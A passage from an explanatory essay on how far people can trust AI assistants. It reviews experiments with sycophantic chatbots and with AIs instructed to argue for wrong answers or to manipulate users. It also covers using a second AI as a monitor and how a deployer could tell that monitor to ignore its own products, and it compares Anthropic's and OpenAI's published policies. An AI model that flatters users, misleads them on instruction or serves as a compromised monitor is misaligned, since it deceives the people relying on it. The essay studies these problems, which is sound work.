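The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning. The gap between people who had started on opposite sides was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. A more sycophantic version reduced the benefit but did not leave people further apart than those who decided alone.

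These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic AI with a franker one, not with having no AI. A sycophantic AI can be worse than a franker one and still be better than none. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can supply facts about investing that the user had overlooked, but its information about a quarrel comes only from one side.

Neither study tested people's judgement on new problems once they no longer had access to the AI. The experiments therefore don't show that people who never hear an objection become worse at answering one, though that is plausible.

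### The case for depending on others

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people often have to believe things without being able to assess the evidence for them. If a patient has good reason to think her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to believe it too. If she insisted on working everything out herself, she would probably end up with worse beliefs.

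Hardwig pointed out that experts are in the same position. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If even physicists must take much of their own result on trust, it makes little sense to tell everyone else to think for themselves about everything.

On this view, for much of what people ask an AI, the goal should be to trust a source that deserves it rather than to judge without help. An AI might be such a source.

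But Hardwig's argument depends on the patient having a good reason to trust her doctor. She may know that the doctor has a licence, that other doctors could contradict him and that he could lose his job for lying. None of these reasons depends on the doctor's word alone. If an AI teaches someone five signs of an untrustworthy AI and then shows none of them, that person has learned very little about whether to trust it, because a dishonest AI could have picked signs that it doesn't show.

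In a 2001 paper on choosing between experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed evidence that a layperson can use, including the experts' track records, their interests and whether other experts agree with them. He added that agreement is weak evidence if the other experts merely repeat what the first one said.

A defender of Hardwig could reply that all of these checks depend on trusting someone else, such as the licensing board or the newspaper that reports on bad doctors. They do, and nobody can verify everything themselves. But a manipulator who controls one source will find it harder to control several with different owners and interests. So an incomplete check can still be useful, as long as the teacher doesn't control it.

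### Learning from the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people need an outside check. In its third experiment, students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI. For each of these students, the AI argued for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

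In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued for a wrong answer to the question the student had got right with the most confidence. The table shows how many students it persuaded to give up their correct answer.

| The AI's first four answers | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students couldn't see the correct answers, talking to an AI repeatedly did not teach them to distrust it. They were no less likely to believe an AI that had been wrong four times in a row, and the 10-point difference in its favour was not statistically significant. When they could see the correct answers, they quickly learned to distrust it.

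However, the AI misled the most students when it had proved reliable before. Seeing the correct answers had shown them how reliable the AI had been, but hadn't taught them how to judge its next argument. A good track record is a reason to trust a source only if the source's motives stay the same, so people still need to check important claims one by one.

Participants were also poor at working out why an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, those who saw it give four wrong answers thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The difference matters because an honest but unreliable assistant may still be safe for simple questions, while a dishonest one may be most accurate on questions where correct answers don't interfere with misleading the user.

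Jones and colleagues point out that in everyday life, people often learn the right answer late or never. An AI tutor could have people practice on old cases with known outcomes, but the answers would have to come from a source the tutor cannot alter, such as court records of proven frauds.

### Asking a second AI

People could also have one company's AI check another's. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected what other companies' models had told people and reversed those models' effect. The guard in the *AI Watchdog* experiment also ran on a separate LLM, and it made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot.

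Neither experiment shows that the second AI must come from another developer. GPT-4o also undid the effect of misleading conversations with GPT-4o. It told people the truth or misled them depending on its instructions, so who writes the instructions matters more than which company developed the model. A bank that supplied both the adviser and the monitor could tell the monitor to ignore the bank's own products, even if the two ran on different companies' models.

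Using chatbots with different owners reduces that danger, but not the danger that they share the same errors. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from many companies, so a man who tells a second chatbot his side of a quarrel may just hear again that he is right. This is Goldman's problem of experts who repeat one another. Asking the second chatbot to argue the other person's side would be a better check, and asking the other person directly would be better still.

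### Practising on planted errors

If people rarely find out when an AI has misled them, a tutor could make mistakes on purpose and reveal them afterwards. Komissarov's course builds on a similar idea and teaches learners to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Three controlled experiments tested parts of the idea.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents.

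The errors made people only slightly more cautious. If the tools had performed as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, a try would have been worth about 45 cents with the better tool and 25 cents with the worse one. Bids differed by only six cents, so people responded too weakly to the difference in quality. They also undervalued the better tool. Participants were told which diagrams were wrong, so the experiment did not test whether they could spot errors themselves.

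Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, came closer to testing that. Their 160 participants learned to recognise subtle prejudice against disabled people. Some practised by talking to a simulated disabled character while an AI coach suggested what to say. For one group, the coach was designed to suggest prejudiced remarks, which participants often rejected. This group improved most at telling prejudiced situations from neutral ones, but also came to judge situations more negatively overall.

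An AI tutor that deliberately gives bad advice as practice may improve people's judgement but also make them more suspicious, so it would need to mix in good advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, rewards and feedback helped people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. But nobody has shown that such practice still helps weeks later or carries over from puzzles to manipulation.

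The tutor would also have to reveal every error it planted. A company that wanted to mislead people on one subject could have its tutor train them very well with planted errors on every other subject. Students would then have good reason to believe they could catch the tutor misleading them, but they would be wrong about the subject the course left out.

### What developers say they want

In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably rely on an AI as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even when they can't verify the information themselves. But it adds that the source must be reliable and that people's trust should respond to whether it is. This combines something close to Hardwig's position with the usual reply to it. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and manipulation, and not to encourage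 reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency as well as honesty and transparency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and OpenAI treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they want. A user who asks for a verdict on a suspicious message should therefore normally get one, rather than a lesson in how to judge it.

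Both policies allow for teaching, but they are statements of intent and don't show how the models behave or whether users end up with better judgement. Outsiders can test a model against the policies, so they are more useful than a model's promise about itself in a chat.

In 2025, Anthropic also introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT and Google a guided learning mode for Gemini. These modes work much like Socratic tutors and are mainly for schoolwork.

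There seem to be no public figures on how many people choose these modes, but related experiments suggest many would not. In the fractions experiment, most people who used the assistant mainly asked it for answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. A majority (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, often because it was the easiest to talk to or seemed to understand them best. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

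But users do not want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. That leaves developers some room to make assistants franker without losing users, especially for practical decisions. People may want comfort when they discuss personal problems, so a tutor that challenges them there will probably have to be one they chose in advance or one a school or employer chose for them.
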